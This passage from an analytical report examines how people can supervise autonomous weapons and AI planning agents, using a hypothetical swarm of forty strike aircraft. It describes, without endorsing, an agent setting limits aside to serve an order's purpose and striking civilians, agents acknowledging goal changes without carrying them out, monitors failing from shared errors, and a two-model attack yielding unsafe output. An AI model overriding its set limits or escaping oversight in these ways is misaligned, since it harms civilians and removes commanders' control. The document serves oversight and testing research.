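The default behaviour after that can differ by task. The aircraft might go on searching and recording for 20 minutes, then climb to regain the signal, then fly home. If they are set to stop when they lose contact, an enemy can protect the launchers by jamming the signal, but if they are set to carry on, jamming blocks the commander's order to stop. Commanders might accept being unable to stop a ship's gun under missile attack, but are unlikely to accept it for aircraft hunting lorries near a town.

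When an aircraft reconnects, the network may deliver stored messages in the wrong order, so that "resume strikes" from 13:02 arrives after "stop strikes" from 13:05. If every order has a version number, the aircraft can discard any that is older than the one it already has. Before it strikes again, it should report which version it followed while out of contact and what it did, and receive the complete current order. Until then, the commander's display should mark it as following an old version, because the rest of the group may already have taken over its squares.

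Nichols wants commanders to build trust in AI agents by observing how they perform when cut off. Staffs could practise this by cutting the link during an exercise and changing the order while the aircraft are out of contact. They would then see what the aircraft do alone and how they respond when the new order arrives.

### Whether AI agents adopt a changed goal

An aircraft's flight software simply applies a new boundary, but an AI agent that plans the search has to work out what a new order means for everything it has already done. Experiments show that agents often get this wrong.

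*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested agents serving simulated airline, bank and shop customers who changed their goals partway through. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. The Gemini figure is doubtful because the team wrote in the appendix that they lacked the credits to measure it.

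"Recovered" means only that the agent acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the customer over to a human. Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o but had a higher overall score on the same tasks, 69.9% against 59.5%. The benchmark's recovery measure is therefore closer to a test of the acknowledgement step than of compliance. It also counts a handover as a failure, though a commander might want an agent to ask a person about a confusing change. The customers often announced their changes clearly, and officers under pressure may not.

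Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether agents could finish a task after the user changed it. They interrupted six models during 165 tasks on websites, usually 60% of the way through, to add, revise or withdraw a requirement. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had succeeded in about 50% of tasks after ten actions and 55% after 30. Some of the failures were probably due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the interruption.

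One of their examples shows how an agent can accept a change without carrying it out. The agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user gave a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form, so its answer described the wrong journey. Similarly, a planning agent might confirm that the coast road is now off limits but leave strikes on it in the aircraft's task lists. The agents in the simulated investment fund made a similar mistake when they kept assets they had bought for an earlier goal.

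Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated the effect of the changes from the difficulty of the task by giving models the same final problem either all at once or through a conversation with six additions, revisions and switches of task. With the conversation, GPT 5.5 scored 80.5% on school mathematics, down from 99.0%, but its software engineering score fell only from 86% to 80%. Switching tasks lowered its mathematics score more than revising details did, to 87.5% after two switches compared with 97.0% after two revisions. Raising a score threshold is like revising a detail, while telling the aircraft to stop hunting launchers and watch warehouses is like switching tasks.

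Restating everything the user currently wanted raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75% on database questions in which the task changed twice. The model scored 80% when it got the whole question at once. A headquarters should therefore send agents the complete new order after each change, not just the amendment. For a major change, it may be better still to start a fresh agent with the new order and a list of what the aircraft are doing.

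Changes are harder for a model to handle when they arrive while it is still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) that accuracy fell by up to 60% when an update came late in the reasoning. Some models also abandoned their reasoning and gave wrong answers when told to hurry, which the researchers call panic. Adding a short instruction fixed the trouble with updates on easier mathematics but only reduced it on harder problems.

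Newer models have replaced nearly all the models in these studies and probably cope better, and none of the tests involved a military system. Still, an urgent order to pause should go straight to the aircraft rather than through an agent's reasoning, and the agent can replan afterwards.

### Who may change what

Hepworth and colleagues distinguish styles of command by who holds the right to decide, from one person to everybody. For the forty aircraft, a sensible division of authority would let any officer on watch tighten the order by pausing strikes, shrinking the area or requiring approvals. Only the commander could loosen it by adding targets, extending the time or accepting more losses. The commander's own superiors might keep control of the 500-metre rule. An officer who wrongly tightens the order may let a launcher escape, so the staff should review those decisions too.

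Two headquarters can still issue changes that are each reasonable but can't both be carried out. Suppose the air headquarters insists on keeping 30 aircraft searching, while the headquarters defending the port orders 15 to follow launchers. Together they need 45 aircraft, but there are only 40. Richard and colleagues warn of the same problem among AI agents, whose outputs can each be valid but conflict when combined. Software may resolve the conflict by applying whichever order came last, without either headquarters knowing.

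Two commanders can also cause trouble by ordering the same correction. If both headquarters see that the south has eight aircraft too many and each orders five north, ten will leave, which is two too many. In the delay model, two commanders who each correct with a strength of 0.6 act like one with a strength of 1.2. With a delay of one step, that combined strength would make the swings grow, even though either commander would be safe alone.

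The simplest remedy is to give each setting one owner and have everyone else send requests to that owner. Each request can include the version of the order it was based on, so that the software can return the request if the order has since changed. The software can also check the combined order before sending it and report that 30 and 15 add up to more than 40. Pauses need a different rule because waiting for the owner would defeat their purpose. Either headquarters should be able to stop the strikes, and if both have done so, the strikes should resume only when both agree.

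## Limits set in advance for events faster than people

A pause order is useless if the harm comes before anyone can give it. Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres a second appears over the horizon, 27 kilometres from a warship. It will hit the ship in 30 seconds, but the ship's short-range gun reaches only two kilometres. The gun therefore has just over two seconds to destroy the missile, less time than a sailor needs to recognise the track and press a button. Because people can't take part in the shot itself, they can only decide beforehand what the gun may shoot at and switch it off afterwards.

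### Automatic ship defence

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that countries have had air and missile defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System combines data from a ship's radars and other sensors into one set of tracks. According to a training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the system can recommend when to engage, or it can fire the weapons and launch decoys by itself.

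The crew choose the mode, enter rules that determine how the ship's combat system reacts to threats, and then watch. The Navy specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* calls these rules "doctrine". One rule might allow automatic fire only towards the north-east, and only at tracks that are faster than 200 metres a second, will pass within a kilometre of the ship and don't answer a friendly identification query.

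Operators can take back control if something goes wrong. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, notes that the Aegis and Patriot systems can return to human control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft share the airspace (Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). But taking back control prevents only further mistakes. If a system wrongly fires every ten seconds and the crew need 30 seconds to realise it, they will stop the fourth shot at best. Scharre still considers the ability to intervene very valuable, and in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) he credits human operators with keeping the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 from turning into mass fratricide.

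The rules must also suit local conditions. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer commander says crews must adjust their systems for their exact location, the temperature and the amount of sand in the air. Otherwise false echoes fill the screen, and a crew that gets used to clearing them "could end up dropping a missile". Another officer says Houthi missiles are easy to recognise but the drones "just act like airplanes". A speed threshold can distinguish a missile from an airliner well enough, but not a slow drone from a friendly aircraft.

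### Operating envelopes

An operating envelope is the area, time, targets and conditions within which a system may act. Its safety depends largely on what besides the intended targets could be inside it. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and allied submarine crews knew where the minefields were, so there was little else it could hit.

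LOCAAS was a small loitering weapon designed, like the forty aircraft, to find hidden missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and attack anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Leaders thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

The forty aircraft search almost four times that area for six hours. Multiplying area by time gives 3,600 square-kilometre-hours, compared with 80 for one LOCAAS if it had searched for half an hour. If surprises are spread evenly over area and time, the aircraft will meet 45 times as many. The staff could reduce this exposure by letting the aircraft search everywhere but strike without asking only in one 50-square-kilometre box at a time, after a fresh look at it. Strikes on launchers elsewhere would have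 to wait for a person's approval.

An envelope also fails if the aircraft miscalculates its position. If an enemy shifts the aircraft's satellite navigation by a kilometre, the aircraft will misplace every no-strike zone by the same distance. It should check its satellite position against landmarks or its motion sensors, and respond to a mismatch as it would to leaving the envelope. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its set time and area to end it or get more input from an operator.

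### Expiry times

Headquarters can make the authority to strike expire unless someone renews it, so it also expires if a lost communications link prevents renewal. Time limits are more useful when they also apply to the information used to justify a strike. A launcher may stay parked for an hour while everything around it changes, so the order could require an image of its surroundings that is less than two minutes old.

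Test results can also become outdated, because an agent that accumulates memory gradually becomes a different system from the one its testers examined. Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which earlier test results no longer count as evidence, and naming someone responsible for whatever remains uncertain.

A time limit can allow too much to happen before it runs out. A five-minute limit permits ten strikes at two a minute, but a hundred at twenty a minute.

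### Caps on the number of actions

A cap limits how many times the machines may act before a person renews their permission. When the forty aircraft mistook a convoy of crane lorries for launchers, they hit 14 more lorries in the time it took to correct them. If they had been allowed only three strikes before someone checked the results, they would have hit three lorries in all.

A cap on strikes has to apply to the whole group, because forty aircraft with a cap of three each can make 120 strikes. A central counter works only while the aircraft can communicate with it. A more reliable method is to issue the group three electronic tokens, each allowing one strike, which nearby aircraft can pass to each other. An aircraft without a token can't fire, even if it has lost its link with headquarters.

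An enemy can use up the cap with three cheap decoys, then drive the real launchers into the open. A busy officer may also renew the permission without checking the results. Caps suit attack better than defence, because a ship with a cap of ten shots that meets twelve missiles will leave at least two of them unengaged. Its crew might instead cap only shots at slow aircraft, which are more likely to be mistaken for friendly ones and leave more time to ask for permission.

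### Stop conditions

A stop condition is a rule fixed in advance that makes a system pause, withdraw or request orders. The forty aircraft might stop striking when two sensors give conflicting data about a target, or when the navigation error exceeds 50 metres.

The rule for starting again matters as much as the rule for stopping. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that a weapon should lose a permission immediately but regain it slowly. Otherwise an enemy with a jammer can make the permission switch on and off repeatedly, and each time it comes back on, the weapon could fire on bad evidence. Suppose a strike requires a score of 95%. The simple rule in the table restores permission as soon as the score is back at 95%, while the slow rule waits until the score has stayed at 97% or more for 30 seconds.

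| Seconds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 97% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Simple rule | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow rule | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The slow rule adds a delay of up to a minute, during which a launcher may fire. Oktenli doesn't want one figure for every weapon, and a ship under a mass attack can't wait 30 seconds.

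Stopping an operation can itself cause harm. If a stop condition switches off the laser an aircraft is using to guide a falling bomb onto a launcher, the bomb will keep falling without guidance and may hit something else. A ship's defence that shuts down when two radars give conflicting readings may shut down while missiles are approaching, and an enemy who knows about this condition will try to trigger it.

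So each stop condition needs a safe state for the system to enter, and switching off is often the wrong choice. Oktenli proposes that a jammed weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on evidence it can no longer trust. An aircraft might lose permission to strike but keep following the launcher and relaying its position. Another article from the Modern War Institute reduces the outcomes to four: act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. For the ship, the safe state might be a narrower automatic mode that still shoots at anything fast and heading straight for the hull.

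### Checking an action before committing to it

A separate program can also check each action against the rules just before it becomes irreversible. When the targeting software proposes a strike, the checking program tests the distance to protected sites, the expiry, the cap and the required approvals. Only the checking program can release the weapon, and the targeting software can't edit the rules or records that the checking program uses.

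The program has to check where a moving target will be when the weapon arrives. Aircraft 12's suspected launcher was 640 metres from a school and moving towards it at 8 metres a second. If a weapon took 20 seconds to arrive, the launcher would be 480 metres from the school at impact, inside the 500-metre limit, although a check of its present distance would have passed. Oktenli adds that a permission should be valid only for the evidence it was based on, so the program should repeat the check if the track or the software version changes before the weapon leaves.

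Such a program is fast and never gets bored, but like the order itself, it protects only the sites on the list.

### A machine that watches the machine

A second system can monitor the first continuously and stop it when the pattern of its actions looks wrong, even if each action passes its own check. This is useful because, as Scharre points out, a whole fleet of machines can make precisely the same mistake at once, which thousands of people are extremely unlikely to do. By comparing strikes across all forty aircraft, the second system could detect that all the targets identified as launchers in the past two minutes came from one convoy.

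The value of a watcher, a second system that checks the targeting software's proposals, depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. Suppose the targeting software gets one proposal in 100 wrong and the watcher misses one wrong proposal in ten. If their errors are independent, about one strike in 1,000 is wrong. But if half of the wrong proposals come from errors in a target database that both systems use, the watcher misses all of those, and about one strike in 180 is wrong. Scharre's example of a shared cause is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a tsunami higher than the flood walls disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

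The automatic monitor that enforces these limits also needs supervision. If it never stops anything, it may be broken, or it may have had nothing to stop. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety systems acted within 13 seconds without fixing the cause. One valve was closed when it should have been open. A repair tag hid its indicator light, and the operators took eight minutes to find it. They took two hours and 20 minutes to find another valve that had stuck open, whose indicator light had failed.

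People can supervise an automated monitor at their own pace, which they can't do with the weapon itself. Every morning, staff can feed the monitor a simulated strike 480 metres from a listed hospital and see whether the monitor blocks it. They can also review what it stopped the day before, since wrongly shutting down a ship's gun is dangerous too. Adding another system to watch the monitor would only give people one more system to check.

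### Circuit breakers without an exchange

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to each other. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. On one day in August 2015, they were triggered more than 1,000 times. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which rival military systems react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a proposal to use similar circuit breakers in military AI.

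Scharre acknowledges that the comparison is limited because war has no referee who can call a time-out. An exchange halts every trader at once, so no trader loses by stopping. If one navy's breaker trips and its enemy's doesn't, the first navy comes under attack without firing back. Each side might prefer that both stop, but neither can safely stop alone. A phone call may not help, because the other side has good reason to lie. When a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in 1983, the Soviets could have used the hotline to ask about them. But as Scharre notes, they would have learned nothing from a denial, since an attacker would deny it too.

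A breaker on one side is still useful against that side's own mistakes, such as the attack on the lorries. It could also slow an exchange without leaving the ship defenceless if it let the ship keep shooting down incoming missiles automatically but held any strike back at a port or an airfield until a person approved it. That would remove one route to a flash war, but only if the enemy can tell a defensive shot from an attack.

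### Authority exercised beforehand

All of these tools move human decisions earlier, and people disagree about whether that is good enough. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University think it is better than the usual arrangement, in which a person is asked to approve a strike. By then, they argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), the software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person has little left to choose from. Asking for approval at every earlier step would give up the software's speed. They would instead build the commander's intent and constraints into the software to shape every decision, an approach they call SYNTHComm.

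The model sorts a system's behaviour by how quickly it changes, or its frequency, *f*. The commander's intent and policy change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. A function A(*f*) describes how the system's behaviour is spread over these frequencies, and a weighting function W(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the risk and the conditions. The result is what the system actually does. The model is an early proposal, and the article reports no test of it. The article also uses the symbol S(*f*) for the resulting behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the diagram.

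Hepworth and colleagues reach a similar position from military doctrine. In their summary, "meaningful human control" usually requires trained and informed operators, a way to intervene in time, predictable equipment and clear accountability. They think requiring a way to intervene is often impractical in war, because the enemy can jam the link it depends on and waiting for the operator gives up the speed that justified using the machine. Under their "meaningful human command", a term from Devitt, the commander delegates within certified limits and the unit's chain of command carries the responsibility. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say beforehand what treatment they would want.

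Critics reply that nobody can write down in advance a judgement about facts they haven't foreseen. One critic, quoted in Army Technology, wants a person to deliberate on every target before every attack, and doesn't count a veto alone as meaningful control. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* adds that sound judgement takes at least a minute. In a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre recalled meeting a little girl while he was a soldier. He believes a robot programmed to follow the laws of war would have fired at her, and he asked how anyone could write the rules for such a case in advance.

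### Thirty people beside a launcher

Suppose a storm starts in the fourth hour of the search. A bus has broken down on the coast road, and its thirty passengers shelter behind a parked launcher, which they take for an ordinary lorry. The launcher scored 97% on both passes five minutes ago, and the nearest listed site is 1,400 metres away, so the order permits the aircraft to strike without asking anyone.

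Annett and Giordano have a good point here. An officer asked to approve this strike would see two images from before the passengers arrived, and would probably approve it. A built-in rule to hold fire if a fresh image shows people near the target would do better, and it would work on all forty aircraft within a second. But somebody has to have thought of the rule, and it has to be absolute. If the presence of people only lowers the weight of the strike, a high enough priority on protecting the port could still lead to an attack. SYNTHComm is also weakest at handling surprises, because influence shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. Unless the weighting counteracts this, the commander's guidance has the least influence when the passengers appear.

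Under Hepworth and colleagues' approach, the outcome depends on how the aircraft interprets the commander's intent. Capable software may well recognise the people in the image, infer that the commander wouldn't want to kill them, and hold fire. But if it is allowed to set limits aside to serve the order's purpose, as the vehicle is in their evacuation story, it could also decide that saving the port justifies the thirty deaths.

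The commander could not have foreseen the bus, as the critics say, but could have foreseen that people might turn up beside a target. A general rule to hold fire whenever the scene has changed since the last look would have covered that. If the passengers were out of sight inside a culvert, an officer watching the video wouldn't have known about them either. Requiring a minute's deliberation before the ship's gun fires would leave the ship with no defence. Work gives a similar example from attack, a weapon that releases 40 small munitions seconds before they strike, so that supervising each one would take 40 operators.

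An order that lets an aircraft fire anywhere within 600 square kilometres for the next six hours raises the question of who is responsible for any deaths. Work holds that human judgement is sufficient when the engagement follows from a deliberate decision to make a lawful attack. But he also requires whoever authorises it to know enough about the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Nobody can know that about so large an area six hours ahead, so his own principles count against the order. US Army War College Press (2026) similarly calls for policy to define human judgement throughout the engagement, instead of focusing too narrowly on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

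Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's use. That is true, but even a long chain may include nobody who could have known about the bus. Annett and Giordano (2026) warned in *Losing the Loop* that moving authority into design and authorisation spreads it among designers, commanders and operators and makes responsibility less clear. It is fair to hold the commander responsible for sending armed aircraft over inhabited land for six hours with no rule about people near a target, but not for failing to predict the bus.

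If the launcher is only parked, the aircraft can hold fire and send the new image to an officer, and little is lost. The decision is harder if the launcher starts to raise its missile, with perhaps two minutes until it fires at a crowded port. An officer might answer in time, but probably won't if other cases are queued or the link is jammed. The aircraft will then follow the instruction the commander wrote in advance for when no answer comes, either "hold" or "strike". Holding fire may let the missile kill people at the port, but the bomb will probably kill the passengers if the aircraft strikes.

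## Testing whether people can supervise a system

A system is supervisable if trained people can in practice understand, predict and correct it in the time available, and testers can measure each of these. For example, an officer may have perhaps two minutes to look at an image of thirty people beside a launcher and answer a query from the aircraft. The staff can test whether officers can do this by staging the event in a simulator and timing them. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testing has concentrated on how well the equipment performs, and not on how it fits in with its operators.

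### Stopping the simulation without warning

The best-supported way to measure what a supervisor knows is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Suppose officers are running the forty-aircraft search in a simulator. The simulation stops at an unpredictable moment, the screens go blank, and the officers answer questions. Some questions are about what was on the screen, such as how many aircraft are searching. Others are about what it means, such as whether the order allowed aircraft 12 to leave its squares. The rest are about what comes next, such as which squares will pass the 60-minute limit in the next 15 minutes. Testers score the answers against the simulator's record, and the search resumes.

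The questions have to cover the whole task, or officers will learn to watch only what is on the test. Testers therefore have to analyze the job in detail before writing them, and can't easily reuse them for another system. The method does work with headquarters staff. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise in which a SAGAT questionnaire appeared on staff members' screens twice a day.

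*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 systematic reviews of methods for measuring situation awareness and recommends SAGAT as current best practice. Mica Endsley, who devised SAGAT, analysed 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions. SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 that used the method as intended. These figures support using SAGAT to compare displays, but they don't show how accurately it assesses an individual officer.

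In an alternative called SPAM, people answer questions while the task continues and the screens stay on. It detected expected differences in only 64% of studies. People can look up the answers and postpone a question until they are less busy, so the results partly reflect workload. Reviewers disagree about which method disrupts people more. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of the 11 that checked SAGAT found such an effect. Other reviews still consider SAGAT's freezes intrusive.

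### Self-ratings and body sensors

It is much easier to ask officers afterwards how well they understood the situation, but most studies that compared the best-known rating scale, SART, with scored questions found no significant correlation between the two. Ratings seem to measure confidence and workload, and people who did well tend to rate their awareness higher even when it was poor. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, SART ratings rose with people's confidence but fell as their accuracy rose. This is a serious weakness in a test of supervision, because an officer who has missed a problem doesn't know to give a lower rating.

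Sensors on the body might reveal a loss of awareness without interrupting anyone. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) had 31 people perform a 24-minute aircraft simulation. Six kinds of sensor recorded their brain activity (by two methods), eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation paused 12 times, and each time people answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of three levels of awareness. The researchers then tried to predict how well people scored on the questions from the sensor data.

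The table shows the models' accuracy on data they had not seen. A score of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Perceiving | Understanding | Projecting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six single-sensor models combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Electrical brain activity and eye tracking only | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

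The signal is real, since none of 50 models trained on shuffled scores did as well as the one in the first row. But it is weak, because even at 0.48 the typical error is only about 28% smaller than from guessing the average. Each person's data also appeared in both the training and test sets, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a new officer. Smith and colleagues caution that the predictions may not yet be useful in operations. A headquarters might one day use them to notice that an officer is losing track during a real watch, which SAGAT can't do, but for now they can't replace questions with known answers.

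### A supervision test for the forty aircraft

An officer can answer every question correctly and still stop a bad strike too late. The staff therefore also need to test whether officers notice and correct departures from the commander's intent in time.

Suppose 20 officers, trained as they would be for service, each supervise four simulated six-hour searches. The testers script an average of two departures per search but vary the number, so that officers can't stop looking after the second. In one departure, the software moves eight aircraft south to flag more vehicles. In another, it strikes crane lorries that it has scored as launchers. The testers also script an equal number of sensible changes that look similar, such as moving eight aircraft south because of a genuine intelligence report. Without these, an officer who stopped everything would get a perfect score.

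Each officer does one search in each of four conditions. The pace is either 15 or 27 cases an hour. At two minutes per case, that would keep an officer busy 50% or 90% of the time. Messages take either two seconds or 90 seconds to arrive, and the intervention window is five minutes. The results below are invented.

| Pace and link | Departures detected | Median time to detection | Corrected within the window | Sensible changes wrongly stopped |
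|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 an hour, fast link | 34 of 40 | 2 minutes | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| 15 an hour, slow link | 32 of 40 | 3 minutes | 24 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| 27 an hour, fast link | 26 of 40 | 5 minutes | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| 27 an hour, slow link | 22 of 40 | 12 minutes | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Detection falls from 85% in the easiest condition to 55% in the hardest, while timely correction falls from 80% to 20%, so the detection rate alone would hide most of the problem. The median detection time counts a missed departure as slower than any detected one, because an average over only the detected ones would improve whenever officers missed a difficult case. Officers also wrongly stop fewer sensible changes when they are busy, but this doesn't show better judgement, because they intervene less often overall.

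The commander can use such results to set the operating envelope. If correcting 80% of departures in time is acceptable but 60% isn't, the aircraft should strike without approval only while the pace is low and the link is fast. Pausing separate practice searches to ask SAGAT questions would help explain the misses. Officers who didn't know aircraft had moved need a better display, while those who knew but thought the move was sensible may need different training. The questions should stay out of the scored searches, because an officer who is asked which squares have gone unsearched learns where to look.

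### Rare failures need many trials

Even 80 six-hour searches leave a lot of uncertainty. If officers correct 32 of 40 departures in time, the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%. The range is wider if a few weak officers account for most of the misses, because the 40 results come from only 20 people and so are not independent.

Showing that misses are rare takes more trials. Testers need officers to catch about 60 departures in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20. If the software departs from intent once in 1,000 cases and an officer sees 24 cases an hour, a departure would occur about every 42 hours, and 60 would take about 2,500 hours. Testers can get 60 in 180 hours by planting two departures in each six-hour search.

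But planting departures makes them about 14 times as common as in service (one in 72 cases instead of one in 1,000), so the test will probably overstate how alert officers would be on a quiet watch. Some long searches with no departure until the last hour would measure their alertness better, though each would produce only one result.

### What defence guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024) comes close to requiring a test like this. It tells operational testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Test strategies must also include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team. But as issued, the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, because the department considered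 test procedures for it too immature.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which covers testing during development, names human-machine teaming and calibrated trust as critical areas. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that, when a person is in the loop, testers focus on whether the interface supports an informed decision. When a person is on the loop, it recommends checking whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond well.

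That is sensible, but a supervisor also has to catch departures that trigger no alert, so the test should include some. The guidebook also suggests measuring how far the result meets the commander's intent, and describes the department's measures of human-machine teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, so a language-model agent that drafts options for a commander falls outside both this guidebook and the 2024 manual.

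### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods can justify confidence in such agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then judged whether the practices could support an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence from tests supports the claim about real operations.

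For the forty aircraft, the claim might be that officers will correct at least 65% of departures within five minutes when the pace is low and the link is fast. The evidence is that officers corrected 32 out of 40 in the simulator. The argument is that the officers, software and departures in the simulator resemble those in service. If the enemy invents a decoy that none of the officers has seen, the count is still correct but no longer supports the claim.

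Richard and colleagues conclude that, with AI agents, the argument is the weak part. They identify eight assumptions behind established tests and find that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try a few examples of each | Two reassignments of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to query |
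| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | The agent gains new tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials sample the same stable behaviour | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Results remain valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its own priorities |
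| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Plans that are each valid can conflict when combined |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | The system keeps changing and leaves less time to react |

The assumption that parts which are safe alone will be safe together can fail badly. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a military system. Richard and colleagues also inferred the eight weaknesses from how agents work and did not test them. Classified programmes may already have solutions to some.

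The paper assesses methods for restoring the first seven assumptions but not the eighth, supervisability, for two reasons. Supervisability is a property of the operator and the system together, so measuring it takes experiments on people, which the paper's set of documents didn't cover. Judging whether an officer relies too much on a system also requires knowing how reliable the system is, and an agent's reliability may keep changing. The paper calls this the largest gap in the field.

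The second reason is a strong objection to measuring trust but a weaker one to the test with planted departures. Because the testers scripted the wrong changes, they can count how many the officers catch without knowing how often the software makes mistakes on its own. They still need to know which version of the agent the officers supervised and how long the result will apply.

### Why test results go out of date

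Militaries usually repeat tests when someone declares a change, such as a new software version, but an agent with a lasting memory can change without anyone declaring it. Suppose the search software passes the supervision test in March. By June it has stored notes from 200 searches, including a mistaken note that lorries with raised rear sections on the coast road are nearly always launchers. The version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test, but the software now mistakes ordinary lorries for launchers, an error the officers never practised catching.

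New tools have a similar effect. If the agent gains access to an allied database in May, it can propose strikes based on records that its supervisors can't open. Officers who took the test also move to other jobs, and those who remain may check less carefully after three months without a problem.

Richard and colleagues describe several ways to notice or limit such changes. The staff can keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when tested, periodically give it a sample of the live agent's inputs, and compare the two agents' responses. They can let the memory change but lock the parts that carry out actions. They can also agree in advance which small modifications need no new approval, as American regulators do for some medical devices. The frozen copy seems the most useful for supervision, because the comparison could reveal the mistaken note about lorries before an officer has to catch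 it. But a difference shows only that the agent has changed, so the staff still have to find out whether officers can supervise it.

### Narrower claims and approvals that expire

Richard and colleagues don't think the public record supports a broad claim that an agent is safe for command and control, but they think testers could support four narrower kinds of claim if the methods mature. Testers could show that an agent is reliable in one defined role and setting. They could check its steps as well as its final answer, which would expose a good plan based on a forbidden source. They could show that software blocks certain actions before they happen. They could also measure how much the agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a task.

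Each of these would make supervision easier to test. For example, if an agent's plans vary widely between runs, officers need to practise on many of them, and a test on one recorded run would be weak evidence of how well they could supervise the next.

Some evidence can come only from using an agent in service, so Richard and colleagues treat approval as a decision that commanders have to keep making. An approval might last 90 days and end sooner if the agent gains a new tool, its behaviour moves too far from the frozen copy's, or half the trained officers leave. Continued measurement can take little effort. A headquarters with four watches a day that planted one harmless departure in each would have 60 results in 15 days, all from real officers on ordinary watches.

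If an expired approval switched the system off, commanders whose approval ran out in the middle of a battle would be tempted to renew it without looking at the test results, which would make the expiry date meaningless. It would be better for an expired approval to limit what the system may do. The forty aircraft could keep searching for and following launchers, but a person would have to approve every strike until a new test showed that officers could still catch the software's mistakes.

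## What law and policy require commanders to know and be able to stop

A headquarters has less choice about the law than about how it tests its officers or how long an approval lasts. Legal rules seldom mention displays or response times, but a rule requiring someone to verify a target or stop an attack implies that the person has access to certain information and some way to intervene.

### Precautions and the duty to suspend

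The central treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

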